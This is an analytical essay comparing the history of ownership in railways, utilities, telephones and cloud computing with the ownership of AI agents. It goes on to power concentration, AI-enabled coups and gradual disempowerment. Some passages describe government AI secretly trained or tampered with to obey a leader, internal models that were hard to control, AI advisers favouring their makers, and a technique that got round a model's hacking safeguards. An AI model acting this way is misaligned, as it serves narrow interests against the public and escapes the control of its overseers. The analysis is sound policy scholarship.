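Businesses in the 1990s typically bought their own servers, as early electrified factories had bought their own generators. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet, and Microsoft and Google followed. A start-up could now rent a thousand servers for an hour, which widened access to large-scale computing much as utilities had brought power to small workshops. But ownership became more concentrated, as a few companies came to own a large share of the machines that other businesses rely on.

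The comparison with electricity has limits. A motor runs equally well on any supplier's current of the right voltage and frequency, but a program written for one cloud company's database may need rewriting to run on another's. The large cloud companies also charged customers to move their data out, until they dropped these fees for departing customers in 2024, as a European law against such obstacles was coming into force. No public commission sets the cloud companies' prices, and they compete with some of their customers by selling their own software.

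Free software didn't prevent this concentration. Anyone may use and change the Linux operating system, which programmers have improved together since 1991. In *Open source software development*, Nuvolari compares such projects to the way the Cornish mines shared engine designs. Linux took much of the server software market that Microsoft might otherwise have had, but cloud companies could use it too, and they had the data centers to run it on.

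An open design may do little to protect its creator, as the company Elastic found. It developed a free search program, Elasticsearch, and earned money from related services. In 2015, Amazon began renting out a ready-to-use version. Elastic tightened its license in 2021 to stop this, but Amazon carried on with its own copy of the older code. Customers could still run either version on their own servers without asking Amazon or Elastic, if they bought the machines and paid someone to maintain them.

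## Which conditions changed who owned earlier technologies

Ownership rarely spread or concentrated across all parts of a technology. For example, thousands of workshops bought electric motors while a few holding companies bought up the power stations. The table shows which parts concentrated and which spread in six industries, the main causes of these changes, and how long the changes took.

| Technology | What concentrated | What spread | What changed it | Years |
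|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Track: seven groups controlled about two-thirds of US mileage by 1906 | Access at published rates, but hardly any ownership | Federal regulation, weak at first | 19 (1887–1906) |
| Telegraphs | Lines: Western Union had over 90% of the US market | Cheaper messages, but not ownership | The telephone in the US; state purchase in Britain | 43 in the US (1866–1909); 2 in Britain (1868–1870) |
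| Telephones | Local and long-distance networks | Local service for a time; later, equipment and long distance | Patent expiry; later, open equipment rules and AT&T's breakup | 14 (1894–1908); 16 (1968–1984) |
| Steam engines | The right to build and improve Watt's design | Engines, then knowledge of how to improve them | Patent expiry, then a journal that shared results | 42 (1769–1811) |
| Electricity | Power stations and control of utilities | Motors; later, utilities and rural lines | Small motors; the 1935 Act; public loans | About 30 for motors (1900–1929); 17 for utilities (1935–1952) |
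| Computing | Large computers, then operating systems, then cloud data centers | Personal computers and the software business | Separate prices for software; machines built from standard parts | 12 (1969–1981) |

Other starting points would give other numbers. For example, the breakup of AT&T came 108 years after Bell's 1876 patent. The only really quick change was Britain's purchase of its telegraphs, which replaced several private owners with a single public owner.

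### Conditions that spread ownership

Smaller machines, such as electric motors and personal computers, spread ownership when people could use them without belonging to a network. But as motors spread, the most efficient size for a power station grew, so workshops that owned motors came to depend on large utilities.

Small equipment isn't always enough to keep ownership spread among many companies, and telephone exchanges are an example. *The Competitive Years*, a history of the industry from 1894 to 1914, reports that a little over ten years after Bell's patents expired, independent companies had 6,150 exchanges with over 2 million customers. That is about 325 customers per exchange, compared with about 840 at Bell's. Small exchanges evidently worked, but Bell regained most of the market because customers wanted to call people on other exchanges.

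Patent expiry has a mixed record too. Bell's share of American telephones fell sharply once its patents expired. Sterling, Bernt and Weiss say the local competition that followed ended in about 1921, when Congress made telephone mergers easier. Fischer, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, attributes AT&T's recovery partly to lobbying and to lawsuits against competitors and their customers. Compulsory licensing in 1956 helped inventors in many industries but did little for other makers of telephone equipment, because Bell's companies kept buying from their own factory. Free access to a design seems to spread ownership only when newcomers can also reach customers.

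Public and cooperative suppliers succeeded mainly in places that private companies hadn't served. Farmers' cooperatives, for example, used cheap federal loans to bring electricity to such places. But city-owned systems' share of all electricity generation fell from about 8% in 1900 to 5% in 1932, because private systems had larger and more efficient power stations.

The effect of limits on financial control depended on who got the shares. According to the SEC staff report, 16 holding-company systems produced 76.4% of the electricity from private utilities from 1929 to 1932. The 1935 Act broke up such systems and limited what they could own afterwards. By contrast, after the 1904 ruling against Northern Securities, its investors got their railway shares back and kept much of their influence.

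These limits do not always last. The repeal of the 1935 Act took effect in February 2006, more than 25 years after the SEC first recommended repeal (Melnyk and Lamb, 2006, *PUHCA's Gone*). An essay on telecommunications law from the think tank Brookings argues that AT&T has "in key respects, reassembled" through mergers since its breakup.

### Conditions that limited owners without replacing them

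Common carriage gave shippers some protection but left the railways with their owners, who kept merging after 1887. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that three things stopped railway owners from taking most of the wealth their lines created. They charged by weight and distance instead of taking a share of the crop's value, they couldn't see which farms were the most profitable, and they were badly placed to go into farming themselves. An Iowa farmer who bought better machinery because the railway had opened up the Chicago market could therefore keep much of the gain.

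Kshirsagar finds similar limits on electric utilities and on the telephone and cable companies that carried the early internet. The telegraph fits this pattern less well, because Western Union could read its customers' messages and secretly passed some of them to a political ally. The limits didn't hold for everyone on the railways either. In the 1870s, an independent oil refiner paid more than Standard Oil for the same journey, and Kshirsagar acknowledges that the 1887 rules had little force for almost two decades.

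Duties to interconnect worked badly while the owner of the network still gained from breaking them. Under AT&T's promise of 1913, independents could reach its long-distance lines only on poor terms, and after 1968 AT&T found new ways to obstruct other companies' equipment. Equal access worked better after 1984, when the local companies no longer had a long-distance business to protect. In the early years, an effective duty would have had to cover the independents as well as Bell. *The Telephone War*, a dissertation on the years from 1894 to 1920, studies how each side refused to connect with the other.

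Coalitions of users whom the owners had harmed were behind most of these rules. Farmers and merchants pressed for railway regulation, first in the states and then in Congress. They needed Congress because states couldn't control interstate rates. As *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains, if a state forced down local rates, a railway might just charge more on interstate traffic.

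American telegraph users also had complaints, but Western Union's lobbyists defeated nearly every bill for four decades. Newspapers may be the reason Britain nationalized its telegraphs and the United States didn't. British provincial papers disliked the news the telegraph companies sold them and wanted a change. The leading American papers belonged to the Associated Press, which had a profitable alliance with Western Union. An owner that shares its gains with the customers best able to complain may never face a coalition against it.

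Substitutes sometimes weakened dominant companies when laws had not. The telephone ended Western Union's dominance, and websites and phones made Windows less important. But AT&T then took control of Western Union, and the internet developed gatekeepers too. According to another Brookings essay, open standards let start-ups flourish online until a handful of platforms came to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and advertising.

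### The limits of six cases

These six cases are mostly American, and they are famous partly because people fought over who owned the technologies. They leave out technologies whose owners never became powerful and most cases in which one country depended on another's network. Reddy suggests that one such case, Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, is a close parallel for AI. Foreign users of those cables could not vote in British elections.

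Several causes also acted at once. Farm incomes were rising while the cooperatives built their lines, and telephone technology was changing when AT&T broke up. The six conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so six cases are far too few to separate their effects. The history can disprove simple claims, such as that ownership always spreads when patents expire, but it can't be used to calculate the odds that ownership of AI agents will spread.

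### Which conditions hold for AI agents

AI resembles the railways and electric utilities in that its suppliers spend heavily before they earn anything, many industries share the same infrastructure, and investors have paid for a construction boom. As happened with electricity, the efficient size of the equipment is shrinking for users and growing for producers. A capable open-weight model now fits on a consumer's graphics card, while the cost of training a frontier model keeps rising. Users can therefore own agents that are somewhat behind the best, as workshops owned motors, but few organizations can afford to train the next frontier model.

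Open-weight models partly serve the purpose that expired patents once did, and Kshirsagar sees them as the main hope for spreading the gains from AI. But developers choose whether to release each new model, whereas patents expire on a fixed date. If developers stopped releasing models, users would keep the ones they had but slowly fall behind. They would also still need access to phones, marketplaces and payment services, much as the equipment makers of 1956 needed customers.

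The other conditions are weaker. Shared standards for connecting agents exist, but an American company generally has no duty to admit a competitor's agent. No cooperative or public supplier in the United States is nearly as large as the big cloud companies. Cloud companies also own stakes in the developers that rent from them, and no law like the 1935 Act limits this. Kshirsagar describes OpenAI and Anthropic as subordinate partners of Microsoft and Amazon. That now seems overstated, since Anthropic also rents from Google and SpaceX.

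A coalition may be forming around data centers. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats opposition to them as part of a struggle over who controls AI. But people who object to a data center nearby don't necessarily want the same thing as a firm that can't move its agents' records. By contrast, farmers and merchants in the 1880s could agree on lower freight rates, which gave regulators something definite to enforce.

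Kshirsagar thinks AI companies are free of the three limits that held back railway owners, because they can see what customers build, they already sell competing products, and no regulator caps their prices. The first two points are strong, at least for models that the developer hosts. The point about prices is weaker, because a fee per token resembles a fee per kilowatt-hour. A bank and a bakery pay the same published rate, whatever the work is worth to them. To take a large share of customers' gains, a provider would need enough market power to keep that rate high, but so far the price of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly.

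*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts almost the opposite, that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several providers, prices close to cost, and most of the value going to users. It points out that a large customer can have more bargaining power than its suppliers, as Standard Oil did when railways needed its freight more than it needed any one railway. But the grid is an odd example of competition, because most American households had one electricity supplier and relied on a state commission to restrain it.

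Three other differences make the history a less certain guide:

- **Labor.** Railway workers had power over their employers because trains stopped without them. In 1916 Congress gave them an eight-hour day to prevent a national strike. Agents that replace workers also remove that threat. In the six industries, however, customers and competitors did more than workers to change the rules on ownership, so this loss may matter more for wages and for politics in general.
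- **Copying.** A second railway between two cities cost about as much as the first, while a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. This helps outsiders when the files are public. When they are private, it lets the owner add agents as fast as it can get chips.
- **Speed.** Bell took 14 years to lose 39 percentage points of market share. By Menlo Ventures' estimate, Anthropic gained 15 points of business spending on models in one year. Besanson puts the length of an antitrust case at five to ten years, and Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets.

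A company that gains customers in a year can lose them just as quickly. Firms may also reorganize around AI more slowly than developers improve it. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI's full economic effect to take time, as those of steam, electricity and computing did. This delay could give governments more time than the pace of new models suggests, though mainly to deal with the firms that use agents rather than those that supply them.

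### Would an AI bust concentrate ownership?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that if the AI investment boom ends in a bust, as the railway boom did, dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*, Wheeler has said that three companies already control two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity.

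The railways of the 1890s support the argument that a bust can concentrate ownership, since the bankruptcies that followed the panic of 1893 let bankers combine competing railways. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that these companies have enough money to survive losses on AI. A bust would also leave more companies failing, and American merger law could make them easier to buy, because it allows an exception for a failing company when no available buyer would do less harm to competition.

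Kshirsagar adds that an AI bust would leave less for newcomers to buy than earlier busts did. Rails and power stations lasted for decades, and internet companies prospered using fiber-optic cable that telephone companies had laid in the 1990s before going bankrupt. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips are useful for only one to three years, so a newcomer that bought two-year-old chips cheaply would be competing against companies with current ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a bust would produce new frontier developers. The argument is weaker for ordinary agent work, because older chips can still run open-weight models, and the buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips.

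Wheeler's argument also depends on the dominant firms surviving the bust with money to spend. Until recently, investors were reassured that large technology companies, unlike the railways, were paying for much of the boom out of profits (Fortune, 2026). But in the third quarter of 2025, capital spending by the largest American technology companies exceeded their earnings from operations for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending, which was $380 billion in 2025 and on course to double in 2026.

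Other buyers might then step in. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could pick up cheap assets, and *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud. Market concentration depends heavily on who buys. If five suppliers each have 20% of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,000. If two of them fail and one survivor buys both, the index rises to 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400. It rises to 2,800 if one outsider buys both, and stays at 2,000 if two outsiders buy one each.

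The electricity bust of the 1930s ended in less concentrated ownership, so busts don't always have the result that Wheeler fears. Congress passed the law that this required three years after Insull's companies collapsed, using evidence that the Federal Trade Commission had begun to collect before the crash. The ruling against Northern Securities came eleven years after the railway panic. Two busts are limited evidence, but they fit the part of Wheeler's warning about regulators, though a government may be able to act after a bust if it has already done the groundwork.

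### The railway comparison and political corruption

Zuckerman (2026) argues in *AI's railroad to corruption* that railway building created enormous private fortunes, that their owners bribed politicians to protect them, and that AI could bring back this kind of corruption. The essay starts from a forecast by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centers will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Railway building took 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890.

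The forecast may prove right, but spending was far below that level early in 2026. Juniewicz (2026) estimates in Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI infrastructure was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. Comparisons with the railways also depend on the years chosen. Columbia Business School reported an earlier estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh of 2.8% and called it larger than the railway boom at its peak, whereas Fortune says railway spending reached nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s.

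Zuckerman's argument depends less on the size of the investment than on what the owners wanted from government. The railway historian Richard White told Thompson that American corruption existed before the railways, but that they created modern political lobbying by trading favors with "friends" in politics and business. Railways depended on public land, loans and permission to build, so one vote in Congress could be worth a fortune to one company. Zuckerman sees something similar in AI companies' efforts to persuade governments to let them train models on authors' work without paying.

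Zuckerman also compares AI companies' influence over what people find and choose with the railways' power over land. A railway could make a town's land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put a station. A company whose agents choose suppliers could do much the same to a factory by leaving it off the shortlist, and its owners might never know.

The comparison holds less well for political conditions. When the railways were buying influence, most Americans did not vote by secret ballot, and state legislatures chose US senators, so a company could win a Senate seat by bribing a few dozen people. Zuckerman acknowledges that the secret ballot and investigative journalism later made American politics more democratic. A better measure of the danger than total spending would be how much of each AI company's profit depends on decisions that officials can make to benefit that company alone,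 such as a contract, an export license or permission to release a model.

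## Can owning an AI workforce become political power?

Railway owners could buy legislators, but they needed a huge workforce to run the trains, and in 1916 the threat of a strike was enough to make Congress act. Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, clerks, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. Several writers on AI think that agents could remove much of this dependence, and that whoever directs the agents could then gain more political power than rich companies have had before.

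The most complete version of the argument is in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote for a nonprofit that gives career advice. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents will be able to do most of the work that large undertakings need.
2. Few people will direct the best agents.
3. Today's checks on power depend on many people's labor, taxes and willingness to obey.
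4. Existing institutions will not adapt in time.

If all four premises are true, a few people could make decisions that bind everyone else, with little to restrain them. The argument needs all four, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance of all four would be about 24%. That would still be alarming for an outcome that Hadshar thinks would be very hard to reverse.

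### Can agents do the work of large undertakings?

80,000 Hours points out that, until now, anyone with a big plan has had to convince a lot of people that it was good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how needing human helpers can restrain leaders. Suppose an organization's leaders want to do something illegal, and each person who has to help has a 1% chance of refusing and telling a journalist. If they need 1,000 helpers, the chance that somebody talks is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.99^1000). If they need only ten helpers and a large number of agents, it falls to about 10%. The calculation is crude, because leaders choose loyal helpers and people are more likely to speak up when others do. It also assumes that the agents never refuse, which depends on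 how developers train them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how an organization might come to need so few people. Agents can do some office jobs, whereas laptops only made the people in those jobs more productive. A company might therefore begin by hiring fewer junior staff. It might then lay off the remaining ones in a recession, when layoffs are easier to justify, and later replace their managers, until only the top executives are left. Drago and Laine expect competition to push reluctant companies to do the same. They accept that regulation, unions and high costs could slow this down, and they call the final stage, a company with no human employees, their most speculative.

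The strongest objection is that a large undertaking is much more than a collection of separate tasks, and teams of agents still coordinate poorly. Physical work is another obstacle. Even Drago and Laine think robots are further off than AI that can do office work, so a group that replaced its office staff with AI would still need people to drive trucks, guard buildings and repair power lines.

One reply is that agents only have to replace the people whose refusal would stop the plan. Agents could soon replace nearly everyone involved in a propaganda campaign, but for now they could replace very few of the people needed to police a city. Replacing them is therefore much more plausible for work done on computers than for the use of physical force.

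### Will few people direct the best agents?

Today anyone with a credit card can rent agents that are close to the best on the market, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. 80,000 Hours accepts that continued competition could keep capable AI widely distributed. But customers can only rent what developers choose to release. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to frontier models "a new form of power".

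Developers already keep some models to themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it, and said that it routinely trains exploratory models only for internal use. Model 2 was noticeably better than Anthropic's released models, but the improvement was smaller than some earlier ones. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limited the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

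By November the question had become more urgent. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models far more capable than the public ones and hard to control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

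Keeping the strongest models internal would make this premise much closer to true. Some of the staff at two or three companies would control the best agents in the world, and outsiders couldn't easily tell how far ahead those agents were, because public comparisons cover only released models. Competitors also couldn't learn from the models' outputs. Selling narrower products would spread some of the benefits, but the company would still decide which tasks customers could use them for.

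Releasing a dangerous model to everyone may not be better than restricting access to it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that restricting access could prevent misuse, and that a developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety. It adds that a race to become that developer could lead rivals to take bigger risks. Developers could avoid choosing between releasing a dangerous model and concentrating access to it by stopping training, but only if their competitors stopped too.

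Employees also acted as a check in this debate. AI companies still need their researchers, who can resign, object or talk to reporters. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic joined them. Such pressure will probably weaken if agents take over more of the research, because a resignation would then harm the company less.

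### How much does power depend on cooperation?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that keep institutions working for people. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is institutions' dependence on people's labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may do more than voting to keep governments responsive, but say it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

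Governments depend on people's work in at least three ways. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work benefits when they are healthy and educated. Soldiers and police come from the population they control, so they may refuse an order or stand aside when others rebel. Officials and judges have some discretion in applying laws, which can soften a harsh rule. Dictators depend on people too, at least to staff their security services. If AI agents did most of this work, a ruler could lose the public's support and still govern.

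In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that democracy doesn't need workers whose labor is valuable. They say people can have power because production depends on them, but also because they could do serious damage if ignored. That ability may stay widespread after human labor has lost its value. They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a byproduct of work. When jobs became less physical, people could stay fit by going to the gym, and societies could similarly find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared.

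Pensioners are some evidence for this view. Most no longer work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to upset them. But their votes count because officials, judges and police carry out the results of elections. If AI agents loyal to a few leaders did that work, an election would bind those leaders only as long as they chose to accept it.

The power to do damage is also a poor replacement for the power to withhold labor. A strike can pressure an employer without killing anyone, and workers can end it once they have a deal. A threat of sabotage is much more dangerous, and a government with good AI surveillance might discover it early. Trammell and Patel show that democracy need not end when labor loses its value, but they leave open what would protect it instead.

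### Will institutions adapt in time?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out most of politics. Jedlička points out that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and that they describe societies sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people form movements, fight over new technologies and change their minds about them.

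They may also act long before AI is powerful enough to do what they fear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The paper uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that happens because people expect very powerful AI.

The history of American railways partly supports Jedlička, since farmers and merchants won rules that the owners had resisted, but it took them decades to get effective ones. 80,000 Hours also expects resistance, because voters, journalists, officials and most rich people would all lose if a tiny group took control. But it worries that these people may not understand what is happening soon enough. Companies may keep their progress secret, events may move too fast, and the AI advisers people consult may favor the companies that made them.

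An invented scenario in the profile shows how owning an AI workforce might become political power. A US president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models from a council on which those companies sit predict economic collapse if the merger doesn't go through. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails without a political fight.

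Kulveit and colleagues add that competition puts those who limit their use of AI at a disadvantage. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits military AI may fall behind a rival. Companies that profit from agents can also spend some of their profits lobbying for looser rules.

Jedlička is right that nobody should assume people will be passive. But a social conflict over AI could lead to emergency powers for a government as easily as to better protection for citizens, so the possibility of resistance makes the outcome harder to predict but not much safer. This premise seems the hardest of the four to judge in advance.

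### Seizing institutions

The argument does not explain how a group would gain power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most sudden way, in which a small group uses AI to take over a government or another powerful institution. Such a group has always needed other people to help, or at least not to resist. The paper's main concern is that military or government AI could obey a particular leader instead of the law, either openly or because somebody had secretly trained it to do so or tampered with it.

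There are good reasons for doubt. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armed forces have strong reason to test a system before they trust it with weapons. Running a million purchasing agents doesn't give a company control of any soldiers. People planning a coup might also fear that AI with goals of its own would turn on them. As 80,000 Hours notes, even a group that captured one government would still be far from controlling the world.

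But a crisis between great powers could lead armed forces to adopt AI before testing it properly. The profile also cites several coups by fewer than 200 soldiers that succeeded because larger forces didn't intervene, so the need for human cooperation didn't fully protect against coups even before AI. This route is the least connected to market share because it depends on whose orders the AI systems inside a government follow.

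### A larger share of income

Owners of AI could also gain power by becoming much richer than everyone else. Income comes either from labor, mainly as wages, or from capital, which includes shares, buildings and machines. Capital income is usually concentrated among fewer people than labor income, so inequality grows if agents shift income from labor to capital.

Suppose the richest 1% of people receive 10% of all labor income and 35% of all capital income. These numbers are invented. If labor earns 60% of the country's income, the top 1% receives

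0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 35% = 6% + 14% = 20%

If labor's share falls to 20%, it receives

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 35% = 2% + 28% = 30%

People who own no capital lose the most when income shifts from labor to capital. If the poorest quarter earns 10% of labor income and owns no capital, a fall in labor's share of all income from 60% to 20% cuts the group's share from 6% to 2%. The economy would have to triple to keep the group's income the same.

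Even if labor earned nothing, the top 1% would receive at most 35% of income unless ownership of capital became more concentrated. Trammell and Patel expect it to, because the rich save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that most people can't buy shares in. If the capital of the top 1% grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 8%, the top 1%'s share would rise from 35% to about 57% in fifty years. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 let small investors buy shares in one such company, but only after much of its growth.

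In the past, according to Trammell and Patel, this process corrected itself. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra machine earned less while workers became more valuable. If capital per worker doubles and the return on each unit falls by more than half relative to wages, capital's share of income falls. Most studies find that economies have behaved this way. Robots that can do any job would remove the shortage of labor, so capital could keep growing without its return falling much. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly all income would eventually go to capital.

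The economist Brian Albrecht thinks this goes too far. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that capital's share could rise a long way and then settle at 60%, 70% or 80%. It would reach 100% only if people had no advantage left in any task, or if investment stayed profitable however much capital there was. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it also makes equipment obsolete. An investor who wants 5% a year from a machine has to earn 15% on it if it loses 10% of its value annually, and 45% if it loses 40%. The example above, with capital at 80%, is still within the range Albrecht considers possible.

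In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that AI could do everything while property law stayed as it is today. He also points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labor. If property law broke down, shares in AI companies might be worth little, but physical control of the AI would matter even more.

### Why a larger income isn't rule over others

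Someone with a very high income still can't pass a law, arrest an opponent or cancel an election. In a country the size of the United States, the richest 1% is more than three million people who disagree about many things, and everyone else outnumbers them 99 to 1. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could even become easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

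Money becomes political power only when officials come to depend on the people who have it. Owners can pay for campaigns and lobbyists, and they can threaten to invest elsewhere. AI could make that threat stronger. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries and starts sending all new investment to the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other in around a decade. If robots that build robots earn 100% a year, it takes one year.

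A single company could also become rich enough for a government to depend on it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labor. An AI company that took in a tenth of that would have $5 trillion in annual revenue, more than seven times Walmart's. Competition could leave it with little profit, but a government that collected much of its tax revenue from such a company would be reluctant to upset it.

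### Would governments still invest in their citizens?

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organizations look after ordinary people both because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organization's hold on power. AI could weaken the first reason by making workers less valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that schooling a child costs a government $100,000 and raises the taxes the child later pays by $150,000, for a gain of $50,000. If agents take most of the good jobs and the extra taxes fall to $20,000, the government loses $80,000. It may still pay for the schooling, but only because voters insist or leaders care.

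Drago and Laine give the same response to people who say that some jobs, such as teaching, will always need humans. Parents may still want human teachers, but governments would have less reason to fund the schools.

Drago and Laine call the problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" in countries that live on oil or minerals. Governments there can raise money from those resources instead of from their citizens, and many neglect their citizens as a result. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and the businesses that rely on them reached such levels, that would be a sign that the intelligence curse was developing.

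The oil countries have had very different results, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Research by Eibl and Hertog, which Drago and Laine cite, suggests that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. That supports the view that the threat of unrest can win people benefits even when the government doesn't need their taxes.

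Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot it early and put it down with drones. They put more hope in strong institutions. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

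Established democracies may therefore resist the intelligence curse better than the name implies. But even Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to collect taxes, judge cases and serve in the army. Oil replaced citizens as a source of money, but AI agents could also do these jobs.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without anyone taking it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which companies, governments and families each hand over more decisions to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply. The importer in Rotterdam lets an agent choose its suppliers, the bank lets another decide who gets a loan, and the tax office lets a third decide whom to audit. Each handover is sensible, but after enough of them, people may be unable to explain or change how the whole system works.

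Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In the milder one, people may be rich and comfortable but have little say over where the economy or the government is heading. In the worse one, they can't reliably get what they need, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Consumer spending currently makes up about 70% of American GDP, so producers have a strong reason to make what people want. That reason weakens if people's share of income falls and businesses sell mostly to each other.

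Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could protect people economically while weakening them politically. Governments now depend on their citizens for tax revenue. If citizens depended on government payments instead, an official who controlled the payments would have power over them. Such a policy would therefore make it more important that the government stays answerable to voters.

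The owners of agents might not end up in charge. A chief executive who overrules the company's agents may lose customers to a rival who doesn't, and investors may push out executives who are slower than the software. 80,000 Hours separates this outcome from its main concern because power could pass to AI systems, leaving no small group of people in control. Ownership would still affect who got the income, but it would be a poor indicator of who made the decisions.

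A gradual loss of influence is hard to prove or disprove because there may never be a single event that marks it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much of GDP comes from AI instead of human labor or other capital. A rise in these figures alone would not prove that people had lost influence, because they can delegate a decision and still be able to take it back. A better test would be how often people overrule their agents and what they lose when they do.

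## Governments, AI companies and countries without their own agents

A government has powers over an AI company that ordinary customers lack. It has police and courts, it can forbid exports, and officials decide whether data centers get building permits and grid connections. It is also a large customer that can buy elsewhere. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, says the Department of Defense has been fighting since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had tried to negotiate the terms of a contract to provide AI for classified systems. A day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own contract for such work.

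AI companies have things that a government can't easily take by force. A government that seized a data center would still need the company's staff to train the next model. The companies also hold the contracts for most of the computing capacity that frontier models need, and public agencies that adopt their agents come to rely on them. AT&T kept its factory in 1956 largely because the Defense Department needed its laboratories.

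Competition between AI companies helps governments, because officials can punish one developer and still buy from another. If only one company could supply the best agents, a government that punished it would have to do without them. Failures and mergers among frontier developers could therefore weaken governments as well as customers.

### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign person could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

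Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Officials were apparently worried about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

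The legal basis was doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips to China, but had never sent one this broad. According to Mayer Brown, the department had said in three published opinions that using software remotely isn't an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

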